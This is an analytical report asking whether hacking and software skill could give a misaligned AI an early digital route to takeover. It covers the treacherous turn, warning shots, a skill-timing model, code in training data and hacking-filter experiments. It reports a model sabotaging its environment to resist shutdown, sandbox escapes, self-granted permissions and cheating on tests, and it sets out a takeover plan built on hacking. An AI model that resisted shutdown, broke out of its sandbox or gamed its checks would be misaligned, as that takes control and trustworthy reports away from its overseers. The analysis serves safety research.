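# Do hacking and software skills give AI an early route to power?

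## The claim that takeover skill comes late, and the objection from code

In a hypothetical AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs and humans cannot take it back. People who study the possibility usually have in mind a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users want. Much of their disagreement is about which of the necessary skills AI will develop early, which it will develop late, and how much trouble people will see in between.

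One common answer is that an AI would be a capable liar years before it had takeover competence, the combined skills it would need to gain control that humans could not reverse. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of lies, bluffs, con artists and spies. Seizing power is much rarer than lying, few of the people who managed it wrote down how, and much of the work is physical, such as moving troops, running power plants and keeping factories supplied.

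The objection from code is that models are also trained on large amounts of code. If hacking, software engineering and running computer infrastructure are enough to start gaining power, AI may develop takeover skills before it has robots and factories.

### How models come by their skills

Developers train leading models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and code, one fragment at a time. This stage rewards accurate prediction rather than truth or usefulness, so the model picks up whatever helps it predict the next fragment, including grammar, chemistry, programming syntax and how fraudsters write to victims.

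Reinforcement learning comes later in training. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best where scoring is easy to automate. Code is the standard example, because a computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and that the gains had been largest in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation.

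An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Someone gives it a goal, and it issues a command, reads the output, and issues the next command. With a command line, a model that knows how to break into a server can do so itself instead of only describing how, as a chatbot would.

AI skills develop unevenly. Bengio and colleagues listed reasoning about physical space among the tasks that were still hard for leading systems at the start of 2026, when the same systems already wrote good code and answered expert-level science questions. Both the claim that takeover skill comes late and the objection to it depend on this unevenness.

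### Three competences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own ends once nobody can stop it. *Treacherous Turn*, a short reference article, explains why an AI might do this. A weak AI gains more from trade and cooperation than from force, and it has a reason to look friendly because its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. Both reasons disappear once the AI is capable enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that an AI with misaligned goals would defeat its own purpose by revealing them while humans control its deployment and shutdown.

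Not everyone accepts this. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources will find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain. Others call the outcome he had in mind a "sordid stumble".

In 2020, AI safety researchers began an online debate that turned the dispute into one about the order in which AIs gain skills. It opened with the claim that most AIs in use will be copies or near-copies of one another, because training a model costs far more than running it. If those AIs were deceptive, they could coordinate, wait and then all defect at once. People would get no warning shot, meaning a visible failure or harmful act by a misaligned AI that comes before a catastrophe and could prompt a response.

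A sceptic answered that this assumes a sudden jump from AIs that can barely deceive anyone to AIs that can carry out a flawless revolt. Without that jump, there could be warning shots. A misaligned AI might bungle a deceptive plan, or a competent one might gamble on a poor plan because its developers were about to replace it. A human or another AI might also expose the misalignment before it did much harm.

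The reply to the sceptic is the argument that matters most for the question of code. It distinguishes three skills: taking over, deceiving, and knowing whether one could take over now. Suppose all three improve smoothly, but deception and self-knowledge arrive before the ability to take over. By the time an AI could make a serious attempt, it could also hide its intentions and judge its odds, so it would wait until the odds were good. The first attempt would therefore succeed, even though none of the skills had improved suddenly.

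Proponents illustrated this with a mutiny on a ship whose captain suspects the crew. Sailors who want to mutiny keep quiet while morale is high and while each is unsure of the others. Discontent may grow gradually over months, but the captain sees nothing until the mutineers are strong enough to win.

The sceptic accepted the mutiny as an analogy for takeover attempts but thought it left out most possible warning shots. Everyone knows that people deceive each other all the time for stakes far below world domination, and the sceptic asked why AIs should be different. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money and spend it on something else. Proponents replied that the executive would try to recover the money or would shut the AI down, so small betrayals would rarely benefit the AI. They conceded that an AI might still benefit if it spent the money on lobbying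 for legal rights or on running a copy of itself in a country beyond the executive's reach, or if it had a short-term goal and did not care what happened afterwards.

The sceptic then estimated the probability of four increasingly serious warning shots, assuming no sudden jump in ability and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AIs able to do the damage in question were doing a significant amount of work. The sceptic gave 95% to petty deception, such as a cleaning robot sweeping dust under the rug knowing that its owner would object, and 90% to acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement by an AI in charge of a company. The sceptic gave 60% to something that would be huge news, such as an AI blowing up a building while hiding the plan from its own users, and 20% to an AI trying and failing to take over the world. The sceptic thought such a takeover attempt unlikely and chose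 20% mainly out of reluctance to give an extreme figure about the future. That figure excludes attempts that only other AIs manage to stop, since humans would already have lost control by then.

Both sides found it plausible that the first takeover attempt anyone sees will succeed. They still disagreed about how much more cautious lesser incidents would make people. The sceptic expected a major increase in caution, and the proponents expected only a moderate one.

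*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis sympathetic to a halt in frontier AI development, supports the gloomier side. It grades possible events on whether they are likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected, and on whether they would lead people to blame AI and to oppose its further development. Cyberattacks score poorly on surprise and backlash. People have heard for years that hacking will get worse, so each attack surprises them less than the one before, and the natural response to an attack that uses AI is to buy defences that use AI. The argument rests on a handful of cases and includes no measurements. Still, the digital route, a path to power whose early and middle steps all go through computers, might well produce warnings that people treat as ordinary crime.

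The claim that deception comes early in this order looks fairly secure. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) says strategic deception requires situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and some grasp of what others believe. It concludes from documented examples that models can deceive strategically, and leaves open the question of when they will. On how well models can hide, it cites a 2025 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues that found no worrying level of stealth or situational awareness, but rapid improvement between model generations. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models distinguished tests from real use more often.

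The claim that these abilities arrive in a fixed order is harder to defend. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review of self-knowledge in AI systems, reports that sophisticated deception, situational awareness and long-horizon planning seem to scale up together. Long-horizon planning is a large part of takeover skill. If these abilities rise together, the time between an AI being able to deceive and being able to take over may be short, and neither side of the debate can rely on a long gap.

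### The objection from code

Set out as premises, the objection runs like this:

1. Code is plentiful in pretraining data, and developers train models heavily on it afterwards.
2. This training produces skill at hacking as well as at writing software.
3. Hacking gives an AI a lasting foothold, such as computers, accounts or money that its developers do not control and cannot easily take back.
4. A foothold leads to hard power, the ability to compel others by force or by control of what they need to live.
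5. All this can happen before AI has physical competence, which is skill at acting on the material world, directly through robots or by running factories, power plants and supply chains.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

A forum post from the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, made an early version of the objection. Its author was tired of takeover stories that depend on nanotechnology or irresistible persuasion and wanted one that needed no magic. The author argued that software engineering at or above the level of the best humans is "one relatively plausible path to AI takeover". The AI would need three abilities: building software from start to finish, finding security flaws about as well as Google's Project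 Zero team, and planning about as well as a moderately bright person. It would then break into more than 95% of devices, hold the world's data and technology hostage, present itself as harmless enough that people grudgingly cooperate, have robots built to run the economy, and only then kill everyone.

The post also gave a reason to expect the skill to arrive. Programs that play against themselves became superhuman at Go and chess, and very strong at messier video games. The author guessed that turning a field of engineering into this kind of game would have an 80% chance of producing superhuman ability, an 18% chance of matching the best humans, and a 2% chance of changing nothing. This forecast has a sound basis for writing code and finding flaws, because success can easily be checked by whether the program passes its tests or the intruder gets in. The later steps of the plan can't be scored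 this way, since no developer can run a million practice rounds of holding a country's data hostage and see how its government, army and public respond. This kind of training therefore makes the first premises plausible but gives much less support to the fourth.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also predicts that AI will become superhuman at software before it becomes superhuman at designing hardware, which fits the order in the fifth premise. But an AI could be better at software than at hardware and still be unable to gain power through software alone. The premises about skill can be tested by experiment, and in 2026 AI agents did break into real organisations' systems. The claim that an AI could get from a foothold to hard power still rests largely on argument.

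### When earlier hacking means earlier takeover

It is tempting to reason that if hacking arrives years ahead of schedule, takeover does too. A simple model, which is this report's own device, shows when that follows. Researchers have imagined many routes to takeover: an escaped AI that builds its own industrial base, a sudden coup by robots, threats with biological or nuclear weapons, humans who hand over control willingly. Each route needs several skills. A route opens when the last skill it needs arrives, and takeover competence arrives when the first route opens. If T is the date of takeover competence, then

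T = min over routes of (max over the skills needed of arrival date)

This example compares two routes to power, using invented dates counted in years from an arbitrary start. The digital route requires the ability to hack, to maintain a rogue deployment (copies of an AI running without the permission or supervision of the people responsible for it), and to turn control of computers into hard power. The industrial route requires physical competence, which arrives in year 15, and any other skills it needs arrive by then.

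| Case | Hacking | Upkeep | Turning control into hard power | Digital route opens | Industrial route opens | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking late | 12 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Hacking early | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Hacking very early | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Hacking early, hard power hard to get | 3 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Moving hacking forward nine years, from year 12 to year 3, brings takeover competence forward by only three. After that, something other than hacking holds up the digital route, so moving hacking from year 3 to year 1 makes no difference. In the bottom row, an AI hacks brilliantly for twelve years before any route opens, and the first to open is the industrial one.

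Acquiring hacking skill earlier changes T only if hacking was the last missing skill on some route and the other skills on that route all arrive before the old value of T. A model's scores on hacking tests therefore show only that one entry in the table is small, while T depends on the largest entry in the row.

The model gives each skill its own date, which leaves out at least one possibility that favours the objection. An AI that hacks well might steal money and hire people to do what it cannot. This would add a route that needs hacking and the management of hired people but no physical competence. The model also leaves out improvements in defence, which count against the objection because a route may require much more hacking skill in year 9 than it would have in year 3.

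### Judgement, and why partial skill may produce failures

In the example, the other two competences are deception, which arrives in year 2, and the ability to judge one's own chances, which arrives in year 10.

If AIs learn to hack early rather than late, the gap between deception and takeover competence shrinks from ten years to seven. The sceptic's hope depends on that gap, because those are the years when people would catch lesser deceptions and act on what they learned, before AIs could take over.

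In this example, early hacking brings takeover closer but also makes failed attempts more likely along the way. A misaligned AI can start a takeover attempt from year 3 but cannot complete one until year 9, and it cannot tell that it would fail, because good judgement arrives only in year 10. During those six years, it might break into systems, overrate its position and give itself away. With late hacking there is no such period, because by year 12 the AI has been a good judge of its chances for two years.

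Which effect is larger depends on how well AIs know their own abilities, which researchers have tested. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. Newer and larger models were mostly no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

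In a second experiment, each model received nine contract offers in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. The tasks were chosen so that the model could solve about half. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that judged its own ability perfectly would average 50 cents per offer. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became choosier after failures and earned much more. Others hardly changed. All of them stayed overconfident, but their choices were close to rational given their own estimates of success. The same pattern would lead an AI to attempt a takeover too soon, because it would overestimate its chance of success.

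The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through multi-step software-repair tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) likewise found that agents systematically overestimate their chances of success, and that adversarial prompting reduces the error without removing it. Barkan and colleagues concluded that poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from several kinds of misalignment. They noted that a failed action in a cyberattack can lead to detection.

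It is unclear how far to trust this evidence in late 2026. The newest models in the contract experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and Barkan and colleagues warned that calibration could improve quickly. The tasks were also small programming problems, which are very different from judging whether a government would give in to a threat. An AI attempting a takeover would not get nine tries to learn from, although practice on simulated networks could teach it a good deal about hacking. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which surveyed models' estimates of the dangers of AI, leaves open whether AI systems are beginning to understand their own capabilities. It cites work in which models predict to some degree which questions they will answer correctly, and sometimes detect changes to their own internal states.

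Even if AIs on average judge their chances of success well, the first of many to act is likely to be the one that most overrates its own, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize. But if developers' precautions block nearly all attempts while abilities keep rising, the first attempt to get past them comes late, from a system more likely to succeed.

Failed attempts do not require bad judgement either. An AI whose developers are about to replace it might knowingly attempt a takeover with a one in ten chance of success, because it will have no better chance later. It would have less reason to gamble if it expected its successor to share its goals.

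## How much of AI training is code

The objection from code starts from the claim that pretraining data contains a lot of code and that developers train models heavily on code afterwards. Some developers publish the make-up of their pretraining data, and code accounts for about 6% to 21% of it. There is less evidence about the later training, and it comes mostly from interviews, prices and a few open training recipes.

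### Code in pretraining

Developers measure training data in tokens, the fragments of text, usually a few characters long, that a model reads and predicts. Many developers pretrain in stages, starting with broad data and moving to more carefully chosen data. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for example, the chip company NVIDIA reports reducing web-crawl text from about 49% of tokens in the first stage to about 38% in the second.

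The table shows how much of the training data was code for seven models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives the figures for Marin and SmolLM3, and *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the figure for Llama 3. The figures for Soofi S and Nemotron 3 Nano, which share an architecture, come from *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). The figures for the other two models come from their own reports, *Olmo 3* (2025) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

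| Model | Code in first or only stage given | Code in second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Marin | 6.1% | – |
| Olmo 3 | 6.9% | – |
| A.X K2 | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| SmolLM3 | 12.0% | – |
| Soofi S | 16.2% | 20.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 18.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 17% | – |

The Soofi S and Nemotron figures include coding exercises with worked answers, which add 1.5 to 6.7 percentage points. A.X K2's share falls back below 10% in its short final stages, so the average over its whole pretraining is about 10%. Llama 3 was already trained heavily on code, though the older Falcon had only 3%.

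Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good case to work through. Its pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, and 6.89% of them are code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work:

0.0689 × 5.93 trillion ≈ 409 billion tokens

That is about 40 billion lines, at roughly ten tokens per line. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need nearly 4,000 years to read them all.

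GitHub code made up only 137 billion tokens, or about 1.5%, of the data the institute originally collected, so the institute repeated it about three times on average. It used little more than half of its web text. These choices made code far more prominent in the training mix than in the original data.

Other developers get more code data by having models generate it. About 35% of the code tokens in Soofi S's first training stage are synthetic: code reviews, questions and answers, rewritten programs, and translations between programming languages. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also counts web pages containing code, tests, and commit messages (the notes programmers attach to each change) as code data.

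Small differences between models may mean little, because developers define "code" differently. The A.X K2 report gives two figures for the second stage of training. Code is 18.8% of the data when the developers sort it by subject, but 7.35% when they sort it by language, probably because explanations of code in a human language then count as that language.

### Security text

The data categories in the reports on Olmo 3, Soofi S and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) include mathematics, academic papers and encyclopedias, but not computer security. Plenty of security material is publicly available, though, on the kinds of site that developers collect data from.

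Vulnerability databases describe hundreds of thousands of known flaws and list the software versions each one affects. Players in hacking contests publish write-ups that explain, step by step, how they broke into a deliberately weakened program. System manuals explain the commands an intruder would use once inside a machine, and shared configuration files show how people set up servers, including their mistakes. A program's public change history can also help an attacker, since a fix shows what the flawed code looked like.

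Even a tiny share of a modern training corpus is a lot of text. If 0.1% of Olmo 3's web text were about security, that would be 4.5 billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion that Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contribute.

Filtering probably removes some of the most technical material. The Olmo 3 team dropped web pages with too many symbols or too few letters, which would remove some pages of attack code. It also took its GitHub code from a collection filtered for educational value. A write-up in ordinary English would pass such filters more easily than a raw server configuration.

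### Why programming suits reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks and an easy way to score each attempt. Repaired bugs in public programs provide both. For each bug, the AI developer takes a copy of the program from just before the repair, when at least one of its tests fails, and gives it to the model with a command line and an instruction to fix the problem. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands. A grader then scores the attempt by rerunning the tests, so nobody has to read the code.

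A task's difficulty also matters, because some common methods train a model by comparing its attempts at the same task. The model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer might discard the task for harder ones.

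Public code is a large source of training tasks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists two sets of tasks for coding agents, one of 90,000 and one of 30,000. The model's developers drew on problems reported on GitHub and scored the results with tests. They found that this training also improved the model at mathematics, general reasoning and other kinds of agent work, so a developer has a reason to train on code even if its customers never write any.

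Barber and Denain describe coding as a huge market where training has already brought clear improvement. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, went further than most. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it took an existing open model, Kimi K2.5, and pretrained it further on data made up mostly of code before starting reinforcement learning. Cursor's researchers also gave a smaller model three different amounts of this extra pretraining and found that the benefit carried over into reinforcement learning.

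Coding is not always central to this stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models. The largest had separate reinforcement learning for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, but not for programming. It still came first or second on most coding and agent tests against four open models of its time. About 15% of the training data released with the family, measured in bytes, is code reasoning and coding tasks, so much of the model's coding skill may come from earlier stages.

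### Environments and spending

A training environment is the set of files, programs and tools that a model can act on while it attempts a task. There is no public count of how many are for coding. The best evidence is an interview in which a researcher told Barber and Denain that "code and math are most plentiful" because the approach began with them.

Interviewees expected faster growth in training on office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. Models often practise these tasks on copies of commercial websites. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that making the copies takes a lot of routine software engineering, much of which laboratories outsource. This training is also relevant to the digital route, because an AI intruder with a stolen password would have to navigate the same kinds of software.

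According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, although a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. A coding environment is usually much cheaper, so builders often make a new one for each task. By one estimate, the computing needed to train on a task costs about $2,400, which is often more than making the task does.

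The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three to five times into 2026, which would probably still be well short of $1 billion. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is a plan under discussion and the second is an investor's estimate of spending across outside suppliers. Computing costs far more than environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

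### Learning to get around obstacles

Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. He thinks training on these problems teaches more than programming, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. In Palisade's experiments, OpenAI's Codex Mini sabotaged its virtual environment to resist shutdown, and wrote that breaking the instruction was necessary to complete the task.

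Ladish traces this to what earned rewards in training. Models work through hundreds of thousands of coding and maths problems, and attempts that get past an obstacle score better than attempts that stop, so a shutdown would be one more obstacle to get past. Ladish guesses that OpenAI rarely trained the model to solve tasks while also accepting a shutdown.

Faulty training environments could also teach a model to cheat. If a developer accidentally leaves a program's later version history in the environment, the model can look up the real fix and copy it. The copied fix passes the tests, so training rewards the cheating.

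The safety researcher Tim Hua has suggested that something similar happened with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic reported that the model tried to reach the internet in about 0.05% of its training episodes and succeeded in roughly one in five of those attempts. Hua estimates that it broke out of its sandbox, the closed-off system where it was training, about 10,000 times and was probably rewarded for it. At those rates, 10,000 escapes would imply around 100 million training episodes.

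This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Palisade observed the behaviour but not its cause, Ladish is guessing about OpenAI's training, and Hua is extrapolating from a few published numbers. Developers are also trying to fix the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees cared more about a task being hard to cheat on than about any of its other qualities, and models had come to cheat less over the previous year.

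If Ladish is right, the account matters more for what models are willing to do than for how well they can hack. A model with no plan to gain power might still break into a system that is keeping it from finishing a task.

### Limits of these records

The companies with the strongest models disclose the least. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the share of code in the training data for their leading models. Many developers of downloadable models, including those behind Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, don't publish it either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls programming data a core part of a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, and describes adding records of agents at work to improve coding, but gives no share. At the shares in the table, that corpus would contain between 2 and 7 trillion tokens of code. Leading companies may well use more code than the table suggests, since they sell coding tools,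 but outsiders can't check.

Models trained on a larger share of code aren't reliably better at coding. In the Olmo 3 team's comparison, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 39.7 on a set of coding tests. Llama 3.1 70B scored 36.3, although it is more than twice the size and its pretraining data had more than twice the share of code. Part of the reason may be that Olmo 3 had a short extra training stage of 100 billion tokens, which included many maths and coding problems and isn't counted in the pretraining share.

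Writing software also differs from attacking it. An attacker looks for inputs that the programmer didn't think to test, often without seeing the source code, and on a machine where one clumsy command could alert the owner. Ordinary coding tasks carry no penalty for being noticed. The two jobs share a good deal, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it misbehaves, but measuring how much skill carries over requires experiments on trained models.

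## Experiments on whether code training also teaches hacking

A controlled training experiment is the most direct way to find out whether learning to write software also teaches a model to break into it. Researchers train several models with the same size, design and amount of training, vary only the data, and give every model the same test. Any difference in scores too large to be luck should then come from the data.

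For hacking, the experiment needs at least three models. One gets neither coding practice nor security practice, one gets coding practice alone, and one gets both. If H stands for a model's score on a hacking test, two subtractions give the answer:

by-product of coding = H(coding) − H(neither)

added by security practice = H(both) − H(coding)

If the first number is large and the second is small, a developer who wants a good programmer will get a good hacker too.

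These experiments also have to keep the tools around the model the same. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a flaw-finding system around a tiny model with 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With hand-made search patterns, a stock of known attacks and a program that confirmed crashes, the system found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a piece of software. Without the hand-made parts, the same model found no flaws that could be confirmed by a crash.

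Training a leading model three times would be very expensive, so the evidence comes from small models and from comparisons that companies made for their own reasons.

### Varying the share of code

Two studies from 2024 varied how much code small models saw in pretraining. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su, Ma and colleagues trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on mixes that ranged from no code to only code. Compared with a model trained only on text, their best recipe scored 8.2% higher on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% higher on world knowledge. It scored about twelve times as high on programming, a large gap that is expected because a model that has seen almost no code can hardly program. Reasoning scores were highest when about a quarter of the data was code, while world knowledge scores fell as code replaced text.

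If an experiment keeps the total amount of training data fixed, adding code means removing prose, and either change could affect a model's scores. To address this, Jackson Petty and colleagues trained two sets of models in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), one in which code replaced prose and one in which code was added to a fixed amount of prose. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, such as translating a sentence into a formal expression, but it could hurt performance on tasks about grammar, word forms and facts about the world.

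So code training teaches some skills other than coding, but not all. Neither team tested hacking, and models as small as theirs would probably have failed any serious test of it. Kimi K3, a leading open model of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the largest model in the first study.

A more recent paper, *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), gives a reason why training on code might help a model act as an agent. An agent gives commands to its tools in a rigid format full of brackets, quotation marks and short labels. The paper examines why a small model trained on 65% code handles these commands better than models trained mostly on prose. It explains that the symbols are very common in code but rare in prose, so a prose-trained model has to overcome a strong tendency to write ordinary prose at every symbol. Code also teaches the rules of the format, because brackets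 in working programs nearly always balance. An AI would need this skill constantly to break into computers, but it would also need it for harmless tasks such as booking flights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security material

The Chinese company Moonshot AI came much closer to the right experiment in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run or change it. Nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released, and Moonshot said it did not want its open releases to extend the limits of AI hacking.

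Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rising steadily with more training after pretraining. Moonshot traced the rise to security content mixed into the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning) and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the release and kept the general coding tasks.

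It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. For each task, the model got the program's source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to write a working exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to run the attacker's own code. The software's usual defences were switched on.

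The table also includes the score of the predecessor, K3, which comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column is inferred from the percentages, as explained below.

| Model | Extra training after K3 | Security material in it | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | none | – | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered version | yes | kept | 90.5% | 19 |
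| K3.1 Pro, as released | yes | removed | 81.0% | 17 |

Removing the security material lowered the score by 9.5 points, from 90.5 to 81.0. The released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, which scored 33.3. The filter removed about a sixth of the total 57.2-point gain.

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the more reliable half, because they differ mainly in the security material. But it may rest on only 21 tasks. A test of that size could produce all three scores, as well as the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for a rival model from DeepSeek. If there were 21 tasks, the filtered version failed four and the unfiltered version failed two. If both were equally good, the filtered version would still have at least four of the six failures about a third of the time by chance. The filter may have had no effect, or a much larger one than the score shows.

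The score may also understate the loss. The unfiltered version solved nearly everything on the test, so a harder one might have shown a gap much larger than 9.5 points.

The jump from 7 tasks to 17 in the comparison with K3 is far too big to be luck, but too many things changed at once to identify the cause. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing used for later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The 47.7-point gain could come from coding practice, from general practice at long tasks, or from security material that the filter missed. A coding task that asks for a bug fix is also a security task if an attacker could have used the bug to break in.

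The filter also doesn't seem to have covered pretraining. Maier says that Moonshot filtered the two later stages of training and that K3.1 Pro started from K3. K3.1 Pro therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned from security write-ups and vulnerability databases. The result shows how well a model can hack without later practice in security, not how well it could hack if it had never read about the subject.

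K3 may also be a misleading starting point. British and American government testers examined it in July 2026 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, K3 may have picked up Fable's strengths in ordinary work without the hacking skill that would normally go with them. Some of the later 47.7-point gain would then be K3.1 Pro's hacking skill catching up with its coding ability.

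On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. This gain of about 5 points is much smaller than the gain of nearly 48 points in hacking, which is some evidence against the idea that hacking is just coding.

Part of the answer may be that small improvements multiply over a long task. If an exploit takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 94.7% of the time succeeds in about a third of its attempts (0.947²⁰ ≈ 0.34). At 99% per step, it succeeds in about four-fifths (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). But long coding tasks also have many steps, and K3.1 Pro improved much less on those. The tests also use different scales, so gains on them aren't directly comparable. Even so, something in the extra training helped hacking far more than it helped coding as Moonshot measured it, and the removed security material accounts for only a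 little of it.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic published no comparison like Moonshot's for Claude Mythos Preview, so people have had to argue about the cause from indirect evidence. Anthropic says, in a statement quoted by Obsolete, that it did not explicitly train the model to hack and that the skill was "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, the second premise of the objection from code is true in a strong form, and any company that builds a good enough coding agent will also give it the ability to hack, even without intending to.

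A model that was "not explicitly" trained to hack may still have trained on security tasks. Moonshot found such tasks in its own training mix, though Maier writes that nobody there had trained the model to hack on purpose. A large collection of coding tasks will contain some security work unless somebody removes it.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, an April 2026 essay written without inside information, argues that Anthropic probably did train the model directly on cyberattacks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning for much the same reasons that programming does. The model's scores had also risen hugely in hacking, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. In the author's experience, a spike in one skill usually means that the developer trained the model specifically for it.

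This contradicts what Anthropic said, and the Kimi result weakens the argument that a spike in hacking scores points to targeted practice. K3.1 Pro's hacking score also rose sharply after Moonshot had removed the security tasks from its training. A spike can evidently appear without much targeted practice, unless Moonshot's filter missed many of those tasks.

Tim Hua's explanation lies between these two. In *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic*, he says training probably rewarded Mythos Preview for breaking out of its sandboxes. If so, the model got a lot of practice at hacking, though nobody intended it. He notes that in some of the break-outs, the model fetched data from the internet that gave it a shortcut through its task.

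Hua got his figure of about 10,000 break-outs by applying Anthropic's published rates to about 100 million training episodes, a number he estimated from public data. If there were only 10 million episodes, the same rates would give about 1,000 break-outs. Hua was estimating to the nearest power of ten, so even if his method is sound, the true number of break-outs could be from about 3,000 to 30,000. He used the same method to estimate that there were about 100,000 episodes in which the model gave itself more permissions inside its environment than it was meant to have.

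That second figure matters more to his argument. A model that repeats one trick 10,000 times learns little after the first few hundred. Hua guesses that Mythos Preview used few distinct ways of getting out. He expects more variety in how it gained permissions, because developers tend to block a method once they discover it, so the model would have needed new ones to keep succeeding.

Hua puts about 70% on his account. Readers of his post raised several objections:

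- A model that earns rewards for breaking out may become keener to break out without becoming any better at it.
- Training environments are a narrow set of targets. Breaking out of them may teach less than an ordinary security exercise would.
- Internet access would help with many tasks. If break-outs really paid, it is odd that the model succeeded in only one episode in 10,000.
- Attacking software takes roughly the same skills as writing it, so a very good programmer that can also hack needs no special explanation.

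The first objection seems the strongest. K3 did poorly on exploit tests, yet Constantin reports that it escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers. Escaping a badly built sandbox evidently doesn't require great hacking skill, and practicing such escapes may not build it. The third objection is harder to weigh because Anthropic's rates are averages over much of the training. A rate that rose during training would suggest that the model was learning to break out, while a flat rate would suggest either that it wasn't or that Anthropic was fixing the holes as fast as the model found them.

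Another reader objected to the title because, as far as anyone knew, Mythos Preview had not run code on Anthropic's own systems outside its sandbox, and so had not hacked the company. Hua changed the title to refer to Anthropic's sandboxes.

Anthropic could test Hua's account with a controlled experiment at the relevant scale, by training the same model in environments that it could not break out of. Hua expects that the resulting model would be noticeably worse at hacking.

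### Can developers separate hacking from coding?

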